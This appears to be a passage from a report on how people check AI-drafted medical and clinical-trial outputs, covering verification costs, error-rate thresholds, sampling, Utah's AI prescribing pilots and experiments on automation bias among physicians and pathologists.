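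The draft would ban large language models from critical manufacturing uses. ICH's guideline for trials contains no such ban, so the sponsor of the hypothetical trial may use one for safety data and has to decide for itself how closely to check its output.

Bhandari also describes a client whose AI tool graded the risk of manufacturing incidents. The quality team approved every grade, and each looked reasonable. The team didn't notice that one site's incidents were always graded medium or low until it compared several months of grades by site. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so the words the model relied on never appeared. Reading single outputs more carefully might never have revealed the fault. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time comparing a few hundred outputs at once.

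### What full checking finds

Trials have long used a form of full checking called source data verification, in which a monitor compares the data a hospital reported with the source records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this makes up 25% to 40% of a trial's costs.

The I-SPY COVID trial offered an unusual chance to see what spending on data verification achieves. It tested 11 treatments in patients with severe COVID-19 at American hospitals. Because of the pandemic, nobody verified the data while the trial was enrolling patients. Instead, hospital staff filled in a short daily checklist of important medical events, and a central group of doctors met weekly to review safety. After all the treatment arms had closed, a federal funder asked for extensive verification.

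*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors checked 340,532 data fields from 333 of the 1,111 patients, and that 1,234 fields (0.36%) needed changing. Nine patients' recovery dates changed, by a median of two days, but no patient's outcome changed between recovery and death. The monitors also asked for 11 extra adverse-event forms. Nine of the events were already recorded elsewhere in the database. The other two, a mild heart attack and a serious gut bleed, were new, and the doctors attributed neither to a trial drug. The conclusions about every treatment stayed the same. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 per error.

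This is good evidence that full verification was poor value in that trial, but weaker evidence about trials in general. The people who designed the data collection also wrote the paper. Hospitals and monitors chose which patients to verify, so the sample was not random. The trial was also designed to detect large benefits, which a few wrong dates are unlikely to hide or create.

An older British cancer trial shows that the effect of checking data can depend on the type of outcome. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, compared results before and after monitors verified the important data on all 533 patients. The survival result hardly changed, even though monitors found deaths missing from the original data. But the estimated odds of tumour shrinkage were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment as with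 the control before verification, and 1.67 times as high afterwards, mostly because the two data sets contained different scans. Tumour response depends on which scans somebody finds and how they read them, so it is easier to misjudge than death.

### Why AI-drafted data may be different

The I-SPY result supports automatic transfer of structured data. The error rate fell from 0.37% to 0.29% at hospitals that began transferring laboratory and medication data automatically. Other changes over the same period may have contributed, but a drop is expected when people stop copying numbers by hand.

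The I-SPY checklist asked staff every day whether each important event had happened and required a yes or no. A language model that drafts entries from free text can overlook an event in a doctor's note without leaving a blank field for anyone to notice. The model may also repeat the same mistake at every hospital.

Suppose the heart drug makes 20% of participants dizzy, compared with 5% on placebo, and the model misses half of all dizziness because doctors often write "light-headed". The trial would report 10% and 2.5%. Although the model misses the same share of cases in both groups, the apparent excess falls from 15 percentage points to 7.5. A few hundred scattered typing errors would not halve the difference. So a low error rate in a trial like I-SPY does not justify skipping checks on AI drafts, and a sponsor needs to measure the error rate of the drafts themselves.

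### Comparing full and reduced checking

The ADAMON study randomly assigned hospitals to different monitoring strategies and concluded that monitoring adapted to a trial's risks was not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring. Abbasi and colleagues cite it as part of "substantial" evidence that verifying less than half of the data is enough. Hamidi and colleagues, whose review included 16 quantitative studies, four of them experiments, call the evidence only moderate.

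None of those studies measured what share of all errors a monitor finds. They reported only the errors that one method found and another missed. This limits what a randomised comparison can prove, because two methods that each catch 30% of errors would look equally good. A finding of "not inferior" means a sponsor loses little by switching to the cheaper method, but both methods could still miss most errors. Hamidi and colleagues point out that a trial must keep calibration records for its measuring devices but not for the people who verify its data.

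Verification misses some errors. In the British cancer trial, monitors missed four ineligible patients whom the original trial team had already identified. Centralised monitoring, the remote statistical review of data as they accumulate, can detect some faults better. Tudur Smith and colleagues got the same survival result from national death records as from verification. They also cite a stroke trial in which central checks first detected invented data on 438 patients at one site, which monitors had missed during their visits.

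It makes sense for a sponsor to verify fewer fields, choose them by risk, and spend some of the savings on comparing hospitals with one another. The evidence does not support cutting verification without replacing it.

### When a check pays

Once a team roughly knows an output's error rate, it can calculate whether checking is worth the time. Let *q* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *d* the share of errors a reviewer catches, *L* the minutes lost to a missed error and *c* the minutes a check takes.

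When a reviewer checks one output, the chance that it contains an error is *q*. The chance that it contains an error and she catches it is *q* × *d*. Each catch saves *L* minutes, so the average saving per check is *q* × *d* × *L*. The check pays if this is more than it costs:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Checking saves time on average when the error rate is above *c* / (*d* × *L*). Suppose a check takes 2 minutes (*c*), a missed error takes 300 minutes to sort out later (*L*), and the reviewer catches 70% of errors (*d*). The threshold is then 2 / (0.7 × 300), or about 0.95%. The 70% is an assumption, and finding the real figure requires testing the reviewers.

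In the invented trial, an error rate of 2% would mean 400 errors in the 20,000 drafts. Reviewers would spend 667 hours checking the drafts, catch 280 of the errors and save 1,400 hours. At an error rate of 0.5%, they would catch 70 errors and save only 350 hours, which is less time than the review takes. A second reviewer is harder to justify because the first has already removed 70% of the errors. If the second catches 70% of the rest, the second check saves more time than it takes only when the original error rate is above about 3.2%.

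The same calculation applies to the I-SPY figures. The 0.36% includes only errors that monitors found, so it already equals *q* × *d*. Verification took about 11 minutes per field, including travel, meetings and reports. It would therefore have been worthwhile only if an average missed error did more harm than losing about 50 hours of work, which is hard to believe when none of the 1,234 errors changed a conclusion.

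The cost *L* should exclude the time needed to correct an error, because somebody has to spend that time even when a reviewer catches the error early. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) subtracts this time in a similar rule, where the reviewer also chooses how long to search. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, correcting it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Lijo's model also predicts that a well-informed reviewer will spend less time checking as an AI system improves, so errors will keep slipping through at the same rate until the system is good enough to need no checking. Buying a better model may therefore speed up the work without reducing the number of errors.

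Overestimating a system's reliability is worse than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the system makes a tenth as many errors as it really does can save about 12 minutes of reviewing per task, but the extra missed errors lead to an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. If she overestimates the error rate tenfold, she wastes about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect only on AI reviewers. When they were given a tenth of the drafter's true error rate, they let a wrong number through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when they were given the true rate. People may behave differently, but the calculation still supports assuming the higher error rate when in doubt.

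Even when the average error rate justifies checking every output, checking only those most likely to be wrong can save more time. Suppose the language model marks 10% of its 20,000 drafts as uncertain, and 8% of those contain an error, compared with 0.4% of the rest. The average is 1.16%, which is above the threshold, so checking every draft is worthwhile. It takes 667 hours and saves 812, a net gain of 145 hours. Checking only the 2,000 uncertain drafts takes 67 hours and saves 560, a net gain of 493 hours.

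This sorting, which the Duke experts and draft Annex 22 both suggest, depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is wrong. In the example, 72 errors would remain among the high-confidence drafts. Someone has to read a random sample of those drafts too, or nobody will notice if such errors become more common.

### Harms that minutes cannot measure

The rule requires a value for *L*, but some harms cannot sensibly be expressed in staff time. For example, a participant can die if a run of fast heartbeats is missed. Another problem is that a hospital saves its own staff time when it skips a check, while the patient bears most of the harm.

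One way to decide whether a person must check an output is to work out how harmful an error would have to be to justify the check. Suppose an AI scribe omits a penicillin allergy from 1 note in 1,000, a check takes 2 minutes and a clinician catches 70% of omissions. Clinicians would spend 2 / (0.001 × 0.7) minutes, or about 48 hours, for each omission they catch. Skipping the check makes sense only if a missed allergy does less harm than losing that much staff time. Few people would say that of an error that can be fatal, so the clinician should check the allergies in every note. This comparison doesn't require putting a monetary value on a life. Lijo likewise recommends reporting the threshold at which the decision would change and letting people who know the stakes judge it.

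Fairness can be another reason not to rely on the average error rate. If 10% of patients speak through an interpreter and 5% of their notes contain an error, while other patients' notes contain none, the overall error rate is 0.5%. Under the rule, the hospital would check no notes, even though the error rate for patients with interpreters is well above the threshold. A hospital should calculate error rates separately for groups that the software may serve badly.

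But a hospital can't spend unlimited staff time preventing every error. Reading all the drafts would take 667 hours that nurses could spend with patients, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that checking unimportant data can take attention away from the data that matter. A short list of outputs that a person must always check, written by clinicians and limited to those where an error could cause death or lasting harm, is better than a general promise to check everything.

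### What a clean sample proves

Deciding which outputs a person must check depends on knowing the error rate, which reviewers usually estimate by checking a random sample. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a rate of 3% and a sample of 100, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if a reviewer checks 100 outputs and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. In general, if *n* checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

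A sponsor therefore needs about 315 checks with no errors found to show that the error rate is below the 0.95% threshold. This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she catches only 70% of them, the limit rises to 3 / (0.7 × *n*), and the sponsor needs about 450 checks.

If even one error is found in 300 checks, the estimated error rate is 0.33%, but the upper confidence limit is about 1.6%, so the sponsor can't yet rule out a rate high enough to make full checking worthwhile.

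The calculation also requires that the checked outputs be chosen at random from all the outputs it describes. If hospitals pick the records, as they partly did in I-SPY, they may pick tidy ones. If 300 checks spread evenly over ten hospitals find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% across the trial, but any single hospital, with only 30 checks, could still have an error rate of nearly 10%. Such a sample could easily have missed the problem at Bhandari's packaging site.

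### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with human review reduced in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

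It is sensible to start with approval in advance, because nobody yet knows the error rate and a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 reviews with no errors found, the upper limit is 0.6%, or about 0.9% if physicians catch 70% of errors. A rate that low may well be good enough for a cream whose usual side effect is sore skin.

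A pilot of 500 reviews may not be enough to show that the software is safe for a small group of patients at special risk. Some acne creams, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 50 is pregnant, 500 reviews would include about ten pregnant patients. Even if the reviews found no errors in those ten cases, the error rate for pregnant patients could still be 26%. If the software can prescribe such a cream, a physician's approval should still be required for each prescription to anyone who is or might be pregnant, however well the pilot goes overall.

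The weekly sample is an even weaker check. If the physician reads 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 2%, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. She would therefore see at least one error in only 33% of weeks. Over four weeks, her chance of seeing at least one rises to 80%. A sample of this size can reveal a lasting problem within a month or two, but it can't protect the patients treated in the meantime.

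In Utah's earlier pilot, which lets AI renew existing prescriptions, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is an improvement, because good results with one kind of drug prove little about another. But a sample's power to detect errors depends on the number of checks, so a small pilot needs to check a larger share. If 2% of renewals contain errors, a 10% sample of 1,000 renewals has an 87% chance of including at least one error, while a 10% sample of 50 renewals is only five checks and has a 10% chance.

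Doctors have resisted the renewal pilot. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies to a letter of concern signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. The state could address some of these concerns by publishing the number of prescriptions checked and the errors found, though better sampling would not settle every objection to software that prescribes. The state should also make each reduction in review depend on those results. If physicians had to correct eight of the first 100 prescriptions, for example, it would be reckless to switch to reviewing them after they are issued just because the first 100 had been checked.

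### A checking plan for the invented trial

The sponsor of the heart-drug trial could divide its reviewers' time as follows. The hours are based on 5 minutes per alert, 2 minutes per entry, an hour for each participant's notes and half an hour for each day of heart trace.

| Possible error | What a person checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alert about a dangerous rhythm | Every alert, at once; about 430 will be false alarms | 36 |
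| Wrong entry for a participant who died or went into hospital | All of these entries, perhaps 1,000, before they enter the database | 33 |
| Wrong entry for anyone else | 100 random entries from each of the ten hospitals | 33 |
| Event missing from the entries | The full notes of 40 random participants | 40 |
| Wrong daily total of atrial fibrillation | 300 random days of trace, half from each treatment group | 150 |

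This comes to 292 hours, compared with more than 18,000 for reading everything. The reviewers need to select the 1,000 high-priority entries from hospital admission and death records, because if the language model chose them, a serious event it misread as minor would escape the full check.

The row on missing events is the easiest to forget. A reviewer who samples the model's entries cannot find events the model missed, so she has to start from the notes. A sample of 40 participants is too small to measure the rate of omissions precisely, but it is large enough to reveal a common omission. If the model leaves out dizziness for several of them, the sponsor can search all 400 participants' notes for that symptom.

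The sponsor should also decide in advance what result would lead to more checking. For example, if a sample of 100 entries from a hospital contains more than three errors, the sponsor might require staff to read all of that hospital's remaining entries, which would take about 60 hours. This rule would trigger the extra reading about 2% of the time at a hospital where reviewers would find errors in 1% of entries, and about 74% of the time at one where they would find errors in 5%.

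## Designing reviews that catch errors

The checking plan for the invented trial assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the work she checks. Experiments with doctors suggest that the real figure can be much lower. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns in a brief that human review of AI output works only if reviewers are effective and consistent, which they are not always.

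Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software did not flag it, such as dizziness recorded in a patient's notes but missing from the drafted entries. She makes a commission error when she accepts a wrong output, such as an entry that grades a fall as "mild" although it put the patient in hospital.

Asking a reviewer to check carefully does little about the causes of missed errors. Approving an entry takes a second, while comparing it with the clinical notes takes minutes. If 98 of every 100 entries are correct, approving an entry without reading it will nearly always turn out fine. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify.

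### When the advice is wrong

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, the experiment can't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

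AI training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

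Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores appear to average all six cases, so if the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

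Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so the result may not be specific to AI. The trial can't settle this, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group without advice. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, compared decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved the decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

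The reply is probably right about the psychology, but the errors get through either way, which is a problem for a hospital that relies on review as a safeguard. If any plausible wrong statement can mislead a doctor, warning her about AI in particular will not help much. She needs information that doesn't come from the software, such as the patient's notes or her own earlier judgement.

### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

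Many organisations try to make reviewers more careful by telling them they are responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this approach on Chinese hospital physicians in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomised 105 physicians into four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician worked on ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination.

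For each case, physicians gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw an AI model's diagnosis and reasoning. They could revise their diagnosis only if the model's differed. Three of the groups read a statement that divided responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers, and the software repeated the message in a prompt before the final diagnosis. In the "dynamic" group, cues about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

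| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Cues at moments of disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but the groups were small, so the true effect could be up to nearly ten percentage points in either direction. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians' confidence a significantly worse guide to their accuracy. Accuracy was also lower with equal sharing, but this could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Cues at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group.

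The confidence figures need some caution. Liu and Wu define the gap for each case as the difference between a physician's confidence and a score of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. A gap of 0.040 would then require physicians to be nearly certain of almost every correct answer and to have almost no confidence in the wrong ones, which is hard to believe when they got 28% of the cases wrong. Liu and Wu more likely compared each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy.

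It is unclear whether the cues worked because they mentioned responsibility or because they appeared at the right moment. The wording and timing differed between groups, and Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The full-responsibility message failed, which suggests that making physicians feel more accountable is not enough. Timing seems the more likely explanation, since a cue that appears when a physician disagrees with the AI shows which case to reconsider. But the other groups also saw prompts before their final answers, so timing alone may not explain the result. A better test would show everyone the same prompt to look again whenever they disagreed with the AI, and mention responsibility to only half of them.

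Until somebody runs that test, a hospital has good reason to try prompts when disagreements arise, but little reason to count a declaration of responsibility as a safety measure.

### Why the denominator matters

Two experiments with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, seem more reassuring because few of the assisted readings changed from right to wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test, as the true percentage. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer, and in another 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to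 a correct one. On average, the AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth.

The rate was far lower in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the team's AI model, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with the model. Pathologists who had been right without the AI adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings.

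Twelve is a tiny share of 5,264, but the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, and nobody can adopt a wrong answer when the AI is right. The same experiment therefore gives very different percentages:

| What the figure measures | Readings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches among all assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Harmful switches when the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 | 10% |
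| Harmful switches when the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right alone | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

The 0.2% is a fair estimate of how often this AI, at its present accuracy, turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one. It is a poor measure of the pathologists' vigilance, because it also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a new scanner raised the AI's error rate from 2.3% to 20% and the pathologists followed it exactly as before, the 0.2% would rise to about 2%. The 35% is a better measure of whether people can resist bad advice, because it includes only readings in which the pathologist had been right without the AI. But it is imprecise, because all 120 readings in which the AI was wrong came from just 15 cases. The 77.5% overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of the 93 readings it counts, the pathologist had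 also been wrong without the AI.

The AI may not have caused all 12 switches, because people don't always give the same diagnosis twice. In another 20 readings, a pathologist who had been right when working alone was wrong the second time, even though the AI was right.

The different denominators also explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. Rosbach and colleagues' model was highly accurate on only about half of the images, so their experts had many more opportunities to make an error by following it. Anyone who sees a low rate of automation bias in a vendor's brochure should ask how often the AI was wrong during the test.

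*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers found no detectable difference in the recorded histories, diagnoses, tests or treatments, which is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's advice. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually agreed with the doctors, so the result doesn't show that the doctors would catch its errors.

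### Coordinators who corrected AI drafts

Reviewing adverse-event entries differs from diagnosing a patient because the reviewer compares text with text. The experiment closest to this kind of review is reported in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* by Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), which comes from the company that developed the AI software used in the experiment. Thirteen clinical research coordinators, the staff who run trials at hospitals, each copied details from two trial protocols into a spreadsheet, such as eligibility criteria, visit schedules and definitions of adverse events. For one protocol they started with an empty sheet, and for the other they corrected a sheet that the AI had filled in.

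Correcting the AI's draft took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 150 minutes for starting from nothing. The corrected sheets also scored higher in five of the six categories of information, with the largest gain in adverse-event definitions, from 46 to 76 points out of 100. These results favor AI assistance, but they don't measure how many of the AI's errors the coordinators caught.

Human correction appears to have improved the AI's scores only slightly. The version of the AI used in the experiment averaged 69.6% across the 23 protocols without correction, and the corrected sheets averaged about 73% when weighted by the number of tasks. Most of the improvement came from the eligibility criteria, where the corrected sheets scored 94% and the AI alone 78%. For adverse-event definitions, treatments and visit schedules, the corrected sheets scored one to three points lower than the AI alone.

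The coordinators therefore seem to have left most of the AI's errors in place. They scored 97% on eligibility criteria even when they started from an empty sheet, so perhaps they corrected well only what they could have done well by themselves. The evidence is thin because each category had only 7 to 11 corrected tasks, which did not cover all 23 protocols. In addition, a language model graded the results, and the coordinators worked on trial plans, not patients' notes.

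### Judging before seeing the output

One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to have her record it before the software shows its answer. She can then compare the two, and the software can detect a disagreement and prompt her to look again. The hospital can also count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement, which is impossible if they see the software's answer first.

The evidence for this is indirect. All of Liu and Wu's physicians judged first, so their experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had seen the AI's output first. Judging first also doesn't fully protect people from the AI's errors. In the experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. In 48 cases their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and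 they gave up the correct answer in 17 of them.

A prompt that appears when the reviewer and the software disagree also fails if both make the same mistake. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, pathologists working alone were also wrong in 86 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong. Many of those errors might never have triggered a prompt.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so it suits short or critical decisions. For example, a cardiologist can decide in a minute whether a heart trace looks dangerous and then open the software's classification. Hospital staff in the invented trial can't write 20,000 adverse-event entries before they look at the drafts. But under the checking plan, reviewers already read the full notes of 40 participants, and they should list the events they find before they open the AI's entries, so that their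 list includes events the model left out.

### Showing the source passage beside each value

Reviewers will often not search a 30-page record for the basis of one entry, so the software should show the relevant passage next to the entry. This probably saves time, but Chanda and colleagues' experiment suggests that a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In one study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did.

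When the AI was wrong, physicians who had initially been right abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI, but in only 2 of 25 where none did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise this support, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source agreed with the AI. A physician already inclined to change her mind may read a source more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

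The danger is probably smaller for adverse-event entries, because the entry is supposed to match the patient's own notes, while a textbook passage can support a general statement that doesn't apply to the patient. If the notes read "dizzy on standing since Tuesday", the reviewer can see at once whether the entry is right. However, the word "dizziness" might come from a list of side effects that the doctor warned about, so the screen should also show the surrounding sentences, the date and the author.

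Source passages can't reveal an omission, because a missing entry has no passage beside it. The system could also highlight the parts of the notes that no entry refers to, so that the reviewer can check them for missed events. Showing the original text is also safer than showing an explanation written by the AI, since explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

### Flagging uncertainty

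Flags can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of them again contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of the advice for each case, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different families.

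The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The paper calls the combination a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting them, but the light also gave physicians new information, much like a second opinion. The light may work less well outside the experiment, because other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted but share the errors that a language model makes by itself. The light would then be green despite the error.

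A model's own confidence can also help reviewers find its errors. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, all 15 cases that the AI got wrong were among the 242 in which it was least confident. The pathologists did not see these confidence values. Flagging those 242 cases would have pointed them to every error while leaving almost two thirds of the cases unflagged.

A flag should state what the reviewer needs to do, such as "Two dates in the notes conflict. Check which is right." A confidence score alone, such as "82% confident", gives the reviewer nothing to look for. An unflagged draft should not count as approved, and reviewers should not know which unflagged drafts are in the random sample.

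### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in the data they review. Both of Qazi's trials used this method, and a sponsor can use it during ordinary work. In the invented trial, reviewers are due to read 100 random entries from each of ten hospitals. The sponsor could add five deliberately wrong entries per hospital, which would take only 100 extra minutes to review.

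If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. If the sponsor had planted only ten errors and the reviewers had caught seven, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would run from about 40% to 89%. The sponsor can use the detection rate to correct its estimate of the real error rate. If the reviewers also found 14 real errors in the 1,000 entries, the entries probably contained about 20 real errors.

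A low detection rate would change the checking plan. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 22% of the readings where the AI was wrong. If reviewers of adverse-event entries caught errors at that rate, the threshold above which checking saves time would rise from about 0.95% to 3%.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the software actually makes and include omissions, such as a draft with one event deleted. They should also be rare. Half of the cases in Qazi's trials contained an error, and reviewers who see errors that often may behave differently from those who see two in every hundred entries. Staff should know that the sponsor plants errors, but not where, and that it uses the results to improve the review, not to punish individuals.

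Above all, an error planted to test a review must never affect a real decision. A trial sponsor should keep planted errors in a separate review copy and confirm that none has entered the trial database. A hospital should use invented patients or closed cases, because another doctor could act on a false allergy in a live record within minutes.

### Limiting volume and protecting time

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts only ten seconds each for half of the images. Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 among 280 estimates in each case. But the estimates in those switches were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimate when they were short of time. With so few harmful switches, the experiment is weak evidence about how often time pressure causes them.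 The researchers also point out that a countdown differs from the pressure of 200 specimens waiting on a desk.

A sponsor can find a sensible limit on reviewers' workload by planting errors and measuring how many they catch at different speeds. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors when they read 30 entries an hour and 45% when they read 60. If 2% of entries are wrong, they catch about 0.42 errors an hour at the slower pace and 0.54 at the faster one. For a large backlog of minor entries, reading faster removes more errors in the time available. For the 1,000 entries about participants who died or went into hospital, the slower pace is better because each missed error could do serious harm.

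Reviewers need time in their schedules that nobody can fill with other work. The software should not offer a button that approves 50 entries at once, and it should record how long each entry was open. If the median is four seconds for entries that take two minutes to check, reviewers are not checking them. A long time is weaker evidence that an entry was checked, since the reviewer may have left it open while doing something else.

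### When review makes a good system worse

A reviewer can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. The checking rule in the previous section left this out. If *q* is again the error rate, *d* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct outputs she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if:

*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *f*

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the AI alone was right 97.7% of the time, but the pathologists who used it were right only 91.7%. They reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong one in 344 of the 5,144 where it was right. In most of those 344, they had made the same wrong diagnosis without the AI and kept it. At these rates, human review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

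According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that wherever AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. A large study of breast screening suggests that the relationship is more complicated.

In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and a further review called arbitration settles disagreements. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took past mammograms from 50,000 women and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. The women's later health was known, so the researchers could check whether the AI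 had flagged cancers that were found only later.

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors originally found only at the next screening, three years later, compared with 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8% and 5.5%, so most of the AI's advantage disappeared. The arbitrators had overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 whose tumours had a recorded location, which may explain why the arbitrators rejected its findings.

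But the arbitrators also rightly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. Arbitration reduced the share of women without cancer who would be sent for further tests from about 12% to 3%. Overall, the combination of reader, AI and arbitration was no worse than the usual arrangement, and the researchers estimate it would cut reading time by about 40%. The readers could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the AI could not do, but they did not see how confident the AI was in each finding.

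Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information the software lacks, or when the software raises many false alarms. It is most likely to do harm when the software is more accurate than the reviewer and the reviewer has only the same image. Even then, good test results alone do not justify removing the reviewer, because the software's accuracy can fall with new patients or equipment.

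A better approach is to limit which AI findings one reviewer can overrule. In the heart-recording study described earlier, the AI missed far fewer dangerous rhythms than the technicians did. A clinic with such a system could let a technician add findings the AI missed, but require a cardiologist to confirm before anyone dismisses a dangerous rhythm. Similarly, Warren and colleagues suggest that screening cases in which the AI is very confident could go straight to recall without arbitration.

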